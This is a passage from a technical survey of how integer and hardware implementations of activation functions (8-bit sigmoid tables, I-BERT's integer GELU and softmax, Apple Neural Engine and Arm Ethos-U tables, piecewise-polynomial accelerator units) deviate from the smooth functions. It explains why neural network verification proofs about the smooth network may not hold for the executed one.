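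A model of the executed network has to reproduce this procedure, not only the formula. The procedure rounds twice, once after the multiplication and once in the shift. If the product is 127.6 and $n=8$, the first rounding gives 128, and the second rounds 128/256, exactly one half, up to 1. A single rounding of 127.6/256 would give 0. The result also depends on how ties are rounded. Dividing −12 by 8 gives −1.5, which the scheme rounds to −2, but the rounding shift on Arm processors returns −1. Jacob and colleagues report that the resulting upward bias caused a significant loss of accuracy, so their code corrects the instruction's result.

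Jacob and colleagues tracked a moving average of each layer's smallest and largest activations during training and set the scale from that range. A verification region can contain inputs that push a neuron outside that range. The executed network then clamps the neuron's value, which would keep growing in the smooth network.

### An 8-bit sigmoid in TensorFlow Lite

Jacob and colleagues computed tanh, sigmoid and softmax in fixed-point arithmetic instead of using tables, because table lookups tended to be slow on processors that handle many numbers at once. TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, later adopted tables for the 8-bit sigmoid and tanh. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* fixes the sigmoid's output scale at 1/256 and its zero point at −128, so the 256 codes cover 0 to 255/256. The input scale varies from layer to layer.

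The source code from TensorFlow (2017) fills the table when the runtime prepares the model:

1. For each input code $q$ from −128 to 127, compute $z=S_{\mathrm{in}}(q-Z_{\mathrm{in}})$.
2. Compute $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in single precision.
3. Multiply by 256, round to the nearest integer and subtract 128.
4. Clamp the result to the range from −128 to 127 and store it.

Once the table is built, evaluating a sigmoid means reading one byte from it. On 64-bit Arm processors, the whole table fits into sixteen vector registers, and the code looks up sixteen activations at a time.

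With an input scale of 1/16 and a zero point of 0, the table covers pre-activations from −8 to 7.9375. Some of its entries are:

| Input code | Pre-activation | Exact sigmoid | Stored code | Read back as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | −8 | 0.0003 | −128 | 0 | −0.0003 |
| −16 | −1 | 0.2689 | −59 | 0.2695 | +0.0006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.7311 | 59 | 0.7305 | −0.0006 |
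| 17 | 1.0625 | 0.7432 | 62 | 0.7422 | −0.0010 |
| 100 | 6.25 | 0.9981 | 127 | 0.9961 | −0.0020 |
| 127 | 7.9375 | 0.9996 | 127 | 0.9961 | −0.0035 |

For code 16, the exact sigmoid times 256 is 187.15, which rounds to 187, and subtracting 128 gives 59. Rounding to the nearest step should produce an error of at most half a step, or 1/512 (about 0.00195). The last row exceeds that bound. Its sigmoid times 256 is 255.91, which rounds to 256 and would give code 128, one more than a signed 8-bit integer can hold. Clamping the code to 127 raises the error to 0.0035, nearly twice the bound. Clamping pushes the error above half a step at every code from 100 up, so an engineer who assumes the bound holds for the whole table would underestimate the error at 28 of its 256 entries.

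Rounding the pre-activation can add more error than the table does. Rounding to a multiple of 1/16 can move the pre-activation by up to 1/32, and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so rounding alone can change the output by up to 1/128, about 0.0078. The two errors cannot both reach their maximum at once, because the sigmoid is nearly flat where the clamp applies. Together they stay below about 0.0098 for every pre-activation, including those outside the table's range. In the earlier example, the accumulator held 1.015625, whose sigmoid is 0.7341. The executed network returns 0.7305, and rounding the pre-activation accounts for five sixths of the difference.

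The executed sigmoid is a step function. Between input codes 16 and 17 the output jumps from 59 to 62, so output codes 60 and 61 never occur. A tiny change in the accumulator can turn input code 16 into 17 and move the output by 3/256, or 0.0117, while the same change would barely move the smooth sigmoid. At the upper end of the input range, all 45 codes from 83 to 127 give the same output.

Rounding also breaks the symmetry $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. At −7.9375 the table returns 0, and at 7.9375 it returns 255/256. The tanh table has a similar flaw. Its output scale is 1/128 and its zero point is 0, so it can return −1 exactly, but its largest output is 127/128.

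The platform's exponential function can still affect the table's entries, because the runtime fills the table on the device. Two math libraries that differ by an ulp would produce different entries only if 256 times the sigmoid fell almost exactly halfway between two integers, which is unlikely in a list of 256 numbers and easy to check. The choice of routine matters more, because the same source file contains an alternative 8-bit sigmoid that uses 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic and no table, and the operator's name does not indicate which of them will run. The operator standard TOSA avoids this ambiguity with a generic *TABLE* operator, which takes the list of values directly. In its pseudocode, published by Arm (2020), an 8-bit input $q$ selects entry $q+128$.

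### 16-bit tables and interpolation

A 16-bit activation has 65,536 possible inputs, so a full table of 16-bit outputs would take 128 kilobytes, more than many microcontrollers can spare. The usual solution is to store fewer values and interpolate between them. TensorFlow's 16-bit softmax uses two tables of 513 entries, one for $e^x$ between −10 and 0 and one for $1/(1+x)$ between 0 and 1. According to Arm's *Softmax Functions*, the documentation for a library that matches TensorFlow's microcontroller version bit for bit, the upper 9 bits of the input select one of 512 intervals and the lower 7 bits give the position within it. The 513th entry holds the value at the right-hand end of the last interval.

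The error of straight-line interpolation is at most the square of the interval's width times the largest second derivative, divided by 8. For the exponential table, the width is 10/512 and the second derivative is at most 1, so the bound is about 0.000048, or a little over one and a half steps of a 16-bit output with scale 1/32,768.

A GitHub user, wwwind, in *accuracy comparison between tf tanh/simoid and the proposed based on LUT*, tested a similar design for the 16-bit sigmoid. It uses 256 stored values and raises them slightly, because a straight line between two points of the sigmoid's upper half lies below the curve. The test program ran every one of the 65,536 inputs through both this table and TensorFlow's fixed-point routine of the time, and compared the results with a double-precision reference. The largest errors, in output steps of 1/32,768, were:

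| Function | Older fixed-point routine | Table with interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 6.39 | 1.02 |
| Tanh | 11.79 | 1.48 |

The older sigmoid's output was also half a step too low on average. The test covers every input, so the largest errors it found are true bounds for this code and input format, apart from negligible error in the double-precision reference.

### Integer softmax

Softmax usually starts by subtracting the row's largest score from each score. With 8-bit scores, each difference is one of 256 integers, so a table of 256 entries holds every exponential that can occur. TensorFlow's 8-bit softmax uses such a table but stores the entries as floating-point numbers, so this part of an "8-bit" network uses floating-point arithmetic. One Android version computes the exponentials in fixed point. It skips scores that are too far below the maximum, adds up the exponentials of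 the rest, and counts the leading zero bits of the sum.

Division is slow on many processors, so the code avoids it by counting the sum's leading zeros. Any sum of at least 1 can be written as $2^k(1+x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, and the count gives $k$. The code then finds the reciprocal of $1+x$, which the 16-bit version looks up in its second table, and shifts the result by $k$ bits.

The outputs of an integer softmax need not sum to 1. The LiteRT specification gives them the same scale as the sigmoid, 1/256. Three equal scores should each get a weight of 1/3, which is 85.33 steps and rounds to 85, for a total of 255/256. In longer rows, the total can be much further from 1, even if everything before the final rounding is exact. With 500 equal scores, each weight is 0.512 of a step and rounds up to a full step, so the total is 1.95. With 1,000 equal scores, each weight is 0.256 of a step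 and rounds to 0, so the total is 0. A proof that assumes the softmax outputs sum to 1, as an analysis of the smooth network may do, relies on a property that the executed network does not have.

### I-BERT's integer polynomials

*I-BERT* (Kim, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) converts an entire language model to integer arithmetic. It uses second-degree polynomials instead of tables, because tables take up memory on the chip and can become a bottleneck. A higher degree would reduce the approximation error, but each multiplication can double the number of bits in the result, so long products overflow.

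A quadratic written as $a(x+b)^2+c$ is easy to evaluate on integers. If $x=Sq$, then

$$a(x+b)^2+c=aS^2\left[\left(q+\frac bS\right)^2+\frac{c}{aS^2}\right].$$

I-BERT keeps all its scales fixed during inference, so software computes $b/S$ and $c/(aS^2)$ in advance and rounds them down to integers. Evaluating the polynomial at run time then takes an addition, a squaring and a second addition, and the result has the scale $aS^2$. The paper's pseudocode also rounds $aS^2$ down to an integer, which must be a misprint, since for a small $S$ it would turn the scale into 0 or −1.

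For GELU, Kim and colleagues replaced the error function by

$$L(u)=\mathrm{sgn}(u)\left[-0.2888\,\bigl(\min(|u|,1.769)-1.769\bigr)^2+1\right]$$

and computed $\tfrac z2\,[1+L(z/\sqrt2)]$, which they call i-GELU. At $z=1$, $u$ is 0.7071. Subtracting 1.769 gives −1.0619, the square is 1.1276, and $L$ is $1-0.2888\times1.1276=0.6743$. Half of 1.6743 is 0.8372, against an exact GELU of 0.8413. The error of 0.0042 is about 27 times the difference between the erf and tanh forms of GELU at the same point.

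Integer arithmetic adds a rounding error. With a scale of 0.01, $z=1$ has the code 100. The constant $b/S$ (with $S$ divided by $\sqrt2$ for the change of variable) is −250.17, which rounds down to −251, and $c/(aS^2)$ becomes −69,253. With these integers, the algorithm gives 0.8354. The total error is 0.0060, of which 0.0042 comes from the polynomial and 0.0018 from rounding the constants. I-BERT applies i-GELU to 32-bit sums, whose scale is usually much finer than 0.01, so the rounding error is smaller in practice.

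Kim and colleagues report that i-GELU has a maximum error of 0.018 between −4 and 4. A calculation with the printed coefficients gives the same maximum, near $z=\pm2.34$. At $z=-2.34$, the exact GELU is only −0.0226, and i-GELU returns about −0.004. Below about −2.5, i-GELU returns 0. Between −4 and 4, the sigmoid formula $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$ has a maximum error of 0.020, and h-GELU, a cruder piecewise formula, has 0.068.

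For softmax, I-BERT subtracts the row's maximum and applies range reduction to each difference, $\tilde x=-z\ln2+p$, where $z$ is now a whole number and $p$ lies between $-\ln 2$ and 0. A shift by $z$ bits supplies the power of 2, and the remaining factor is

$$e^p\approx0.3585\,(p+1.353)^2+0.344.$$

For $\tilde x=-1$, $z$ is 1 and $p$ is −0.3069. The quadratic gives 0.7364, and a shift by one bit halves it to 0.3682. The exact value is 0.3679.

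The paper reports a maximum error of 0.0019, but the printed coefficients give about 0.0021, near $p=-0.14$, presumably because the paper rounds them. They also produce a jump at the edges of the interval. The approximation returns 0.50009 just above $\tilde x=-\ln2$ and 0.50014 at $-\ln2$, where the shift changes. It therefore rises slightly as $\tilde x$ decreases past that point, while the exponential falls. A jump of 0.00004 is negligible for accuracy, but a verifier that bounds an activation by evaluating it only at the ends of an interval relies on the function being monotone.

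Kim and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of the language model RoBERTa, using GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average score rose from 86.0 to 86.3 for the smaller model and from 89.0 to 89.5 for the larger. On four of the tasks, the larger model scored 92.7 with i-GELU, 92.3 with exact GELU and 92.0 with h-GELU. They could not explain why i-GELU scored higher than exact GELU. On an NVIDIA T4, 8-bit versions of a related model, BERT, ran 2.4 to 4 times as fast as single-precision versions.

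These scores do not show that i-GELU can replace GELU without harm, because Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the integer models and the weights could adapt to the approximation. A verification proof should therefore treat the fine-tuned network with i-GELU as the original, since nobody trained or ran those weights with exact GELU.

### Integer-only transformers since I-BERT

Later designs replaced the quadratic with bit shifts. *QUARK* (2025) converts $e^x$ to a power of 2 using only shifts and additions, by multiplying $x$ by 1.0111 in binary, which is 1.4375, instead of $\log_2 e\approx1.4427$. The error in the exponent grows with the score's distance from the row's maximum. For a score 8 below the maximum, this step alone makes the exponential 2.9% too large. QUARK also builds GELU from the same circuit, using the sigmoid formula and the fact that $\sigma(z)$ equals the first output of a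 softmax over $z$ and 0.

I-ViT, an integer-only scheme for image models, also uses shifts to compute its exponential, ShiftExp. Its version of GELU first subtracts the largest value in the whole vector, which would cancel out in exact arithmetic. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) found that, with the wide range of activations in object detection, this subtraction pushes many inputs into the region where ShiftExp is least accurate. The paper's revised formula treats each activation separately again. The difference also matters for verification, because each output in I-ViT's version depends on the vector's largest value as well as its own input, whereas smooth GELU uses only that input.

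*TR-PTQ* (October 2026) quantizes transformers without retraining them. It warns that the formula $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$ is reliable only in models trained with it, and that substituting it into a model trained with exact GELU noticeably reduces accuracy. Its method fits a separate scaling factor on each of several intervals and reuses the factors for positive inputs on negative inputs. This reuse is sound for a formula of the type $z\,\sigma(\alpha z)$, because both the formula and exact GELU satisfy $f(-z)=f(z)-z$. The paper instead justifies it by stating that GELU is an odd function, which is false, since GELU(1) is 0.841 and GELU(−1) is −0.159. A proof that took oddness as an axiom would give wrong results for every nonzero input.

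Attention has become the main target because 8-bit arithmetic has made matrix products so fast. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *IntAttention* that softmax and the conversions around it took 13–19% of attention time on Arm CPUs in single precision, 23–30% with 16-bit matrix products and 57–65% with 8-bit ones. *Taming the Exponential* (2026) makes a similar argument for small devices and proposes a surrogate for softmax that takes less computation.

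IntAttention keeps the whole computation in integers and needs no retraining. It subtracts each score from the row's maximum, clips the difference at a threshold, looks up the exponential in a table of 32 entries, and divides by the row's sum to get 8-bit weights. The table is coarse. If its entries are 0.2 apart, for example, and the code picks the nearest one, an exponential can be off by about 10%. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless report strong overall accuracy on language and image models. Their code ran up to 3.7 times as fast as 16-bit floating point and up to twice as fast as ordinary 8-bit attention.

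IntAttention sets its scales at run time. It divides the largest absolute value in each array of queries, keys or values by 127 and uses the result as the scale for the entire array. A change in one element can therefore change how every other element rounds and the integer at which clipping begins. A verifier has to treat the scale as another function of the input, whereas it can treat I-BERT's fixed scales as constants.

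In *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) returned to tables and extended integer arithmetic to training. Their scales are also set at run time but are always powers of 2, and only about 30 different exponents occur in practice. A GELU table covering every combination of 8-bit value and exponent therefore needs about 7,700 entries. During training, every right shift rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. An image classifier reached 94.7% accuracy with random rounding and 89.3% with ordinary rounding on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. If a deployed network kept the random rounding, $g$ would have a set of possible outputs for each input.

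### Listing an integer activation in full

Shalby and colleagues describe each nonlinearity as "a finite map tabulated once at initialization". Any deterministic integer activation with a fixed input format is also a finite map, whether the chip reads a table or evaluates a polynomial. Someone who has the code can therefore tabulate the activation by running it on every possible input. This takes 256 evaluations for an 8-bit input and 65,536 for a 16-bit input. I-BERT's GELU takes a 32-bit input, so it needs about 4.3 billion evaluations, roughly as many as in the exhaustive searches that Gladman and colleagues ran on single-precision library functions.

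The list replaces most of the error analysis. It gives the exact maximum error, including cases like the clamped upper end of the sigmoid table, and shows whether the function is monotone. Comparing the lists from two devices shows whether they run the same activation. The list is also an exact piecewise-constant function with at most 256 pieces in the 8-bit case, so a verifier for piecewise-linear networks could in principle use it directly, without a surrogate that has an error term.

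Listing every input works for single activations but not for whole networks. A softmax over 128 scores of 8 bits each has $256^{128}$ possible inputs, although its exponential and reciprocal steps are small enough to list separately. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has $256^{784}$ possible values. To prove a property of the whole network, a verifier has to account for how the listed activations combine with the integer sums between them, for instance by encoding every bit of the computation for a solver.

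## Activation tables and polynomial units in accelerators

Chip designers can also build interpolated tables like TensorFlow's into hardware. A dedicated circuit stores a few dozen or a few hundred points on the activation function and joins them with straight lines. Apple and Arm ship accelerators that do this. Research designs from 2026 place the segments unevenly or use quadratic or cubic pieces instead of lines.

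### How a piecewise-linear unit computes

Most recent designs have the same three parts, as Hao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FQA*, describe them: an index generator that finds the segment, a small memory that holds each segment's coefficients, and a unit that multiplies and adds. Suppose that a sigmoid table covers inputs from −8 to 8 with 32 equal segments, each 0.5 wide. For $z=1.2$ the unit works as follows:

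1. Find the segment. Since $(1.2+8)/0.5=18.4$, the input lies in segment 18, counting from 0. This segment runs from 1 to 1.5.
2. Read the slope and intercept. The line through $\sigma(1)=0.73106$ and $\sigma(1.5)=0.81757$ has slope 0.17303 and intercept 0.55803.
3. Multiply and add. The result is $0.17303\times1.2+0.55803=0.7657$. The exact sigmoid is 0.7685.
4. Clamp if necessary. An input outside the table gets a constant, here $\sigma(-8)$ or $\sigma(8)$. Both are within 0.00034 of the sigmoid's limits, so clamping adds little error.

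The points where segments meet are called knots. The error bound applied earlier to TensorFlow's 16-bit exponential table comes from a short argument. Let $L$ be the line through a smooth function $f$ at the knots $a$ and $a+h$. Fix a point $z$ between them and choose the constant $C$ for which

$$F(t)=f(t)-L(t)-C\,(t-a)(t-a-h)$$

is zero at $t=z$. Then $F$ is zero at $a$, $z$ and $a+h$. A smooth function with three zeros has a second derivative that vanishes somewhere between them, so $f''(\xi)=2C$ at some point $\xi$. The error at $z$ is therefore $\tfrac12 f''(\xi)(z-a)(z-a-h)$. The product of the two brackets is largest at the midpoint, where its size is $h^2/4$, which gives

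$$|f(z)-L(z)|\;\le\;\frac{h^2}{8}\,\max|f''|.$$

The sigmoid's second derivative has a maximum magnitude of $1/(6\sqrt3)\approx0.0962$, reached at $z\approx\pm1.317$. With $h=0.5$, the error bound is $0.03125\times0.0962\approx0.0030$, which is close to the actual error of 0.00298 at $z=1.25$.

Rounding adds to the approximation error. In fp16, the 16-bit floating-point format with 10 stored bits of significand, rounding the slope, intercept, product and sum can introduce a total error of about 0.0006 at $z=1.2$, about a fifth of the approximation error.

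### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple has built a Neural Engine into every iPhone chip since 2017 and every Mac chip since the M1. Apps reach it through Core ML, Apple's machine learning framework. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, reports that Apple documents none of the engine's arithmetic, and reconstructs it by running test programs, mainly on the M1 and M5, and decompiling Apple's private compiler, driver and firmware. Bryngelson took the format of the activation tables from the decompiled code and measured the errors below on an M1.

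The engine multiplies in fp16, adds the products in a wider accumulator and rounds the result back to fp16. ReLU needs no table. For sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other activations, the engine reads a table of 33 knots, evaluates slope times input plus intercept in fp16, and clamps inputs outside the table's range. The largest errors Bryngelson measured were 0.0034 for sigmoid, 0.0017 for tanh and 0.0059 for GELU.

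Bryngelson attributes these errors to the limits of fp16 storage and says that the engine's outputs match the correctly rounded function to about half an ulp. This cannot be right for sigmoid, because half an ulp in fp16 is 0.00024 just below 1 and the measured error is fourteen times that. Approximation by straight-line segments is a better explanation. The table's range for sigmoid is −9.938 to 8.320, and 32 equal segments over that range have an error bound of 0.0039, close to the measured error. For GELU, 32 equal segments from −4 to 4 would have a bound of 0.0062, which is also close to the measurement.

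The same calculation does not match the measured error for tanh, which is 0.0017. Equal segments from −4 to 4 would allow an error of 0.0060, more than three times as large. If the table covered only 0 to 4 and the engine used the symmetry of tanh for negative inputs, the bound would be 0.0015, close to the measured error. This layout is a guess, and the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

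When a developer's network contains a sigmoid, the compiler defaults to a table that it labels high-precision instead of the plain sigmoid table. Bryngelson describes this second table as covering a wider range with finer steps near zero. Elsewhere in the same work, however, the knots have a fixed step, and a table with 33 equally spaced knots cannot be both wider and finer. Bryngelson also doesn't specify which of the two tables produced the error of 0.0034. The decompiled list of hardware modes contains a third variant, a "hard" sigmoid, and separate entries for GELU and a sigmoid approximation of GELU.

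Some of the tables' values would contradict assumptions that seem safe in a proof. GELU and swish (also called SiLU) are both exactly 0 at 0, but the engine's tables give −0.000543 for GELU and −0.001259 for swish. Fp16 can represent numbers thousands of times smaller than these, so the offsets come from the tables rather than from rounding.

Very large inputs are a bigger problem. On the M1, a matrix product whose result reaches 32,768 becomes infinity, although fp16 can store numbers up to 65,504. The table for softplus, the function $\ln(1+e^z)$, returns 0 for an infinite input. If a network applied this table to such a product, a pre-activation slightly above 32,768 would produce 0, where exact softplus gives more than 32,000.

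The M1's results are more repeatable than those of many GPUs. For a fixed network and input, it returned identical bits in every repetition, including 200 runs of a matrix product, and also after recompilation and in different batch sizes. The executed network $g$ therefore has a single output for each input on that chip. The M5 can give a different output, as in one test sum that the M1 rounds to 2048 and the M5 computes as 2050.

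A developer may not know whether the Neural Engine ran the network. Core ML divides the work between the CPU, the GPU and the engine, and treats the app's preference as a hint. Apple lets developers read the planned placement of each operation, but according to Bryngelson, a program has no documented way to confirm where a computation ran. The same sigmoid could be computed from a table on one device and with an exponential routine on another.

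### Arm's table operator and the Ethos-U compiler

When Arm's tools export a network with TOSA's *TABLE* operator, the network contains the table that defines the activation, not only the activation's name. For inputs wider than 8 bits, Arm's pseudocode calls a separate lookup function.

The compiler for Arm's Ethos-U processors, which are small neural accelerators for embedded devices, builds both 8-bit and 16-bit activation tables. TensorFlow Lite fills its 256-entry sigmoid table on the device, but Arm's source code shows that the Ethos-U compiler computes the values beforehand and stores them as constants in the compiled network. The device's math library therefore doesn't affect the table, and an engineer can inspect the exact values before the product ships.

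The compiler fills an 8-bit table using much the same steps as TensorFlow Lite. It then replaces the activation with an addition of zero followed by a table lookup. The addition gives the hardware an operation to attach the table to. If two activations need identical tables, the compiler loads the table once and reuses it.

For 16-bit activations, the table has 512 equal segments. Each 32-bit entry uses half its bits for the value at the segment's left end and half for the difference between that value and the next. The compiler adjusts the stored values slightly, as in the 16-bit sigmoid table that wwwind tested. It measures the gap between the curve and the line at the middle of each segment and moves the left-end value by half that gap, which balances the error above and below the line.

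With so many segments, linear interpolation causes little of the error. If the input range is −8 to 8, each segment is 1/32 wide and the interpolation error bound for an unadjusted sigmoid table is about 0.000012, less than half of one output step at a scale of 1/32,768. Most of the remaining error comes from rounding. To reproduce it, a verifier also needs the chip's rule for rounding interpolated values, which the table does not contain.

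The reference implementation of the 8-bit reciprocal square root calculated its output instead of using a table, so Arm's engineers printed the output for every possible input and copied the numbers into the compiler as a table. According to a comment in the source code, the values never change.

### Placing the segments

Segments of equal width use more knots than necessary where the curve is almost straight. The sigmoid bends most near ±1.3 and hardly at all beyond ±6. Knots can instead be placed closer together where the second derivative is large, so that every segment has the same maximum error. With 32 segments between −8 and 8, this can reduce the error from 0.0030 to about 0.0007.

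Unequal segments make the index generator more complicated. With equal segments, a subtraction and a scaling give the index directly. Unequal segments usually need one comparator for each internal boundary, as Hao and colleagues explain, so a unit with 32 segments needs 31 comparators. The Flex-SFU accelerator, an earlier research design, uses unequal segments, with shorter ones where the function curves most.

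Xiang and Wang (2026), in *DAPA*, place the knots according to the data instead. They run a trained network on sample inputs, record the pre-activations, and choose knots so that each of 16 segments receives an equal share of them. Within a segment they fit the line by least squares, giving more weight to common values. The measure they minimise is

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b p(z)\,\bigl(\psi(z)-\hat\psi(z)\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

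where $p$ is the density of the observed pre-activations, $\psi$ is the exact activation and $\hat\psi$ is its replacement. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary mean squared error.

The weighted error is a much better predictor of the change in a network's accuracy than the unweighted error. Xiang and Wang compared both with the change in accuracy of three image classifiers under various approximations. The correlations were 0.65, 0.94 and 0.97 for the weighted error, against 0.19, 0.32 and 0.49 for the unweighted error. In GPT-2, an older language model, replacing GELU with 16 segments fitted using the unweighted error raised perplexity from 29.37 to 36.50, while segments fitted using the weighted error raised it only to 29.47. However, one of the eight image classifiers they tested, DeiT-Base, did better with the unweighted fit.

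A research prototype circuit computed GELU 16 times as fast as earlier 16-bit designs and used one sixteenth as many multiplier blocks. The reported results do not link it to any commercial chip.

Weighting by the data makes the approximation worst on rare inputs, which is a serious drawback for verification. Suppose the pre-activations of a GELU follow a standard normal distribution. With 16 equally likely segments, the last knot is at 1.53, and a single line covers every larger input. The weighted fit makes this line too steep for large inputs, with an error of about 0.08 at $z=4$. This is more than ten times the largest GELU error measured on Apple's engine, although only about 1 in 30,000 pre-activations would exceed 4.

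Sampling more data would not solve this. Xiang and Wang found that the number of sample images hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 81.46% and 81.51% for one classifier with 16 segments. An engineer verifying such a network needs the largest error over the whole range that the pre-activations can reach.

### Units of higher degree

A polynomial of degree 2 or 3 follows a curve more closely than a line does but needs more multiplications per input. The table below gives error bounds for the sigmoid from −8 to 8 with 32 segments. The last three rows use Chebyshev interpolation, which chooses the points where the polynomial and the function agree to bring the error close to the minimax error.

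| Segments | Multiplications per input | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, lines through the knots | 1 | 0.0030 |
| Equal, Chebyshev lines | 1 | 0.0015 |
| Equal, Chebyshev quadratics | 2 | 0.00008 |
| Equal, Chebyshev cubics | 3 | 0.000003 |

This accuracy lets a designer use fewer segments. Seven equal cubic pieces have a smaller error than 32 Chebyshev lines and need 28 stored coefficients instead of 64. In fp16, though, the extra accuracy is soon lost to rounding, which can introduce an error of 0.00024 in a result just below 1. That is three times the error of the quadratics.

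*Uni-SFU* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a single function with polynomials of different degrees. Its example divides SiLU into 11 unequal segments: two constant, four linear, two quadratic and three cubic. The design method starts with equal segments, moves one boundary at a time to reduce the error, and then uses dynamic programming to find the best assignment of degrees for each possible hardware budget. Because one unit normally has to serve several activations, a final search looks for the smallest circuit that can run all the required ones.

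Earlier designs use the same polynomial degree for every segment of a function. UFP, for example, uses cubic Chebyshev polynomials throughout. According to Sun and colleagues, this wastes storage and multipliers on parts of the curve where a line would be enough.

The unit supports six activation functions in 32-bit floating point and occupies 6,800 square micrometres in a 22-nanometre process. The mean squared error was at most 8.22 × 10⁻⁸ for each function. Substituting the approximations into more than 700 image networks and three language models reduced accuracy by at most 1.02%.

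The mean squared error of this unit corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0003, but it does not bound the worst-case error. An error of 0.009 on one thousandth of the input range would give the same average. Smooth polynomial pieces are unlikely to have such a large error over such a narrow range, but a proof would need the maximum error of each piece, which is easy to compute from the coefficients.

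Hao and colleagues do optimise the maximum error. They distinguish two versions of it:

$$\max_z|f(z)-h(z)|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_z|f(z)-h_q(z)|,$$

where $h$ is the fitted polynomial and $h_q$ is the polynomial after the designer has reduced its coefficients and intermediate results to a limited number of bits. A proof about the chip needs the second. Designers usually find the best $h$ first and then round its coefficients, but Hao and colleagues show that the best rounded coefficients can be well away from the rounded best coefficients, especially if the circuit also discards low-order bits after each multiplication.

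Their method therefore works out how far the best rounded coefficients can lie from the unrounded ones and searches that whole range. For sigmoid, the resulting circuit needs less than half the area and power of the previous best piecewise design. Like the unit of Sun and colleagues, it is a research design. Hu's search for GPU polynomials also tests candidates after rounding.

### Using the chip's table in a verifier

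If the chip already computes with line segments, a verifier can use those instead of choosing its own. Suppose that the table has knots $k_0,\dots,k_n$, with value $y_0$ at the first knot and slope $m_i$ after knot $i$, and that the unit holds its output constant outside the table, so that $m_{-1}=m_n=0$. In exact arithmetic, the activation is

$$\hat\psi(z)=y_0+\sum_{i=0}^{n}(m_i-m_{i-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-k_i).$$

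A table with 33 knots thus becomes a sum of 33 ReLUs, which an exact verifier for ReLU networks can analyse. The surrogate $s$ and the executed activation differ only by rounding, so in the sigmoid example at $z=1.2$, the error term would shrink from about 0.0036 to 0.0006.

The extra ReLUs make the problem harder to solve, but the verifier rarely needs all of them for one neuron. If it can prove that a pre-activation stays between 0.9 and 2.1, only four of the 32 segments matter. If a table's clamped value differs from the value at its last knot, the function jumps there, which MILP can represent but a sum of ReLUs cannot.

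Quadratic and cubic units do not fit this scheme because their pieces are not linear, but they avoid the difficulty that the exponential causes for exact verification. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order, which are enough to describe a network built from piecewise polynomials. The algorithm is far too slow for realistic networks, so in practice a verifier would again replace the pieces with lines and add an error term.

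All of this requires the knots, the values and the clamping rule. For an Ethos-U processor, the compiled network contains them. For Apple's engine, Bryngelson extracted the coefficients from the compiler's binary file, and warns that such private interfaces change with operating system updates. A proof based on extracted coefficients would have to name the chip and the software version, and someone would have to recheck the table after every update.

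Even without documentation, an engineer can record an activation's output for every finite input, as with an integer activation, because fp16 has only 63,488 finite values. The M1 returns the same bits every time, so a single pass would capture the complete function, including rounding. The test has to run the activation in the same setting as the real network, because the compiler can merge an activation with the preceding layer and might then choose a different table. The results would also be valid only for the chip generation tested.

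Engineers can also avoid the vendor's table by building the activation from a linear layer, ReLUs and another linear layer, arranged as in the formula above. The Neural Engine has an instruction for custom activation tables, but Bryngelson found that the compiler rejects every attempt to use it. On an M5, the layered construction reproduced a bell-shaped curve that none of the built-in activations provides, exactly to fp16 precision. A developer could choose the knots, train the network with the resulting activation and give the same knots to the verifier, though each neuron would need more computation.

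## Which network a verification claim describes

Proofs about a chip's own activation table are still unusual. Most published claims that a sigmoid network is robust come from tools that read the weights from a file and use their own mathematical description of the sigmoid. A reader has to look up that description to know what such a claim covers.

### How verifiers enclose a smooth activation

GenBaB, part of the widely used verifier α,β-CROWN, verifies networks with activations other than ReLU. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines the network as a function on real vectors. For a classifier, $h(x)$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and GenBaB tries to prove that $h(x)>0$ everywhere in the region. Because $h$ uses the exact sigmoid, a successful proof is about the smooth network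 $f$.

The tool cannot evaluate the sigmoid at every point, so it encloses the curve between two lines. Suppose that a pre-activation $z$ lies between 1 and 2. The sigmoid bends downwards for positive inputs, so the chord between its two ends lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at 1.5, and with the coefficients rounded outwards,

$$0.1497z+0.5813\;\le\;\sigma(z)\;\le\;0.1492z+0.5939.$$

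For negative inputs the curvature is reversed, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. On an interval that contains 0, the chord may cross the curve. The tool then uses a tangent instead, and can move the tangent's point of contact to improve the final bound.

Next, the lines replace the sigmoid in the following layer. To bound a sum from below, the tool uses the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. It repeats this back to the input, which leaves a single linear bound $h(x)\ge A_0x+c$. If every input coordinate can move by $\varepsilon$ from $x_0$, the smallest value of that bound is

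$$A_0x_0-\varepsilon\|A_0\|_1+c,$$

where $\|A_0\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

For the toy network $h(x)=3\sigma(x)-2.192$ with $x_0=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lower line gives $h(x)\ge0.4491x-0.4481$. The smallest value of this bound on the region is 0.0010, which proves that $h$ is positive there. But the 8-bit sigmoid table described earlier, with an input scale of 1/16, returns 187/256 at $x=1$. This makes the computed value of $h(1)$ −0.0006, even if the chip does the rest of the calculation exactly. The proof is correct, but the property it establishes for $f$ does not hold for $g$.

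When the bound is not good enough, GenBaB splits an interval in two and draws new lines on each part. Halving an interval brings the lines about four times closer together. GenBaB takes its splitting points from a precomputed table designed to keep the area between the lines small. A badly chosen point slows the proof but cannot make it wrong, because the lines are valid on both parts. On 100 hard CIFAR-10 test images, splitting raised the number that Shi and colleagues could verify from 28 to 58 for a small sigmoid network and from 44 to 82 for a GELU network of the same size.

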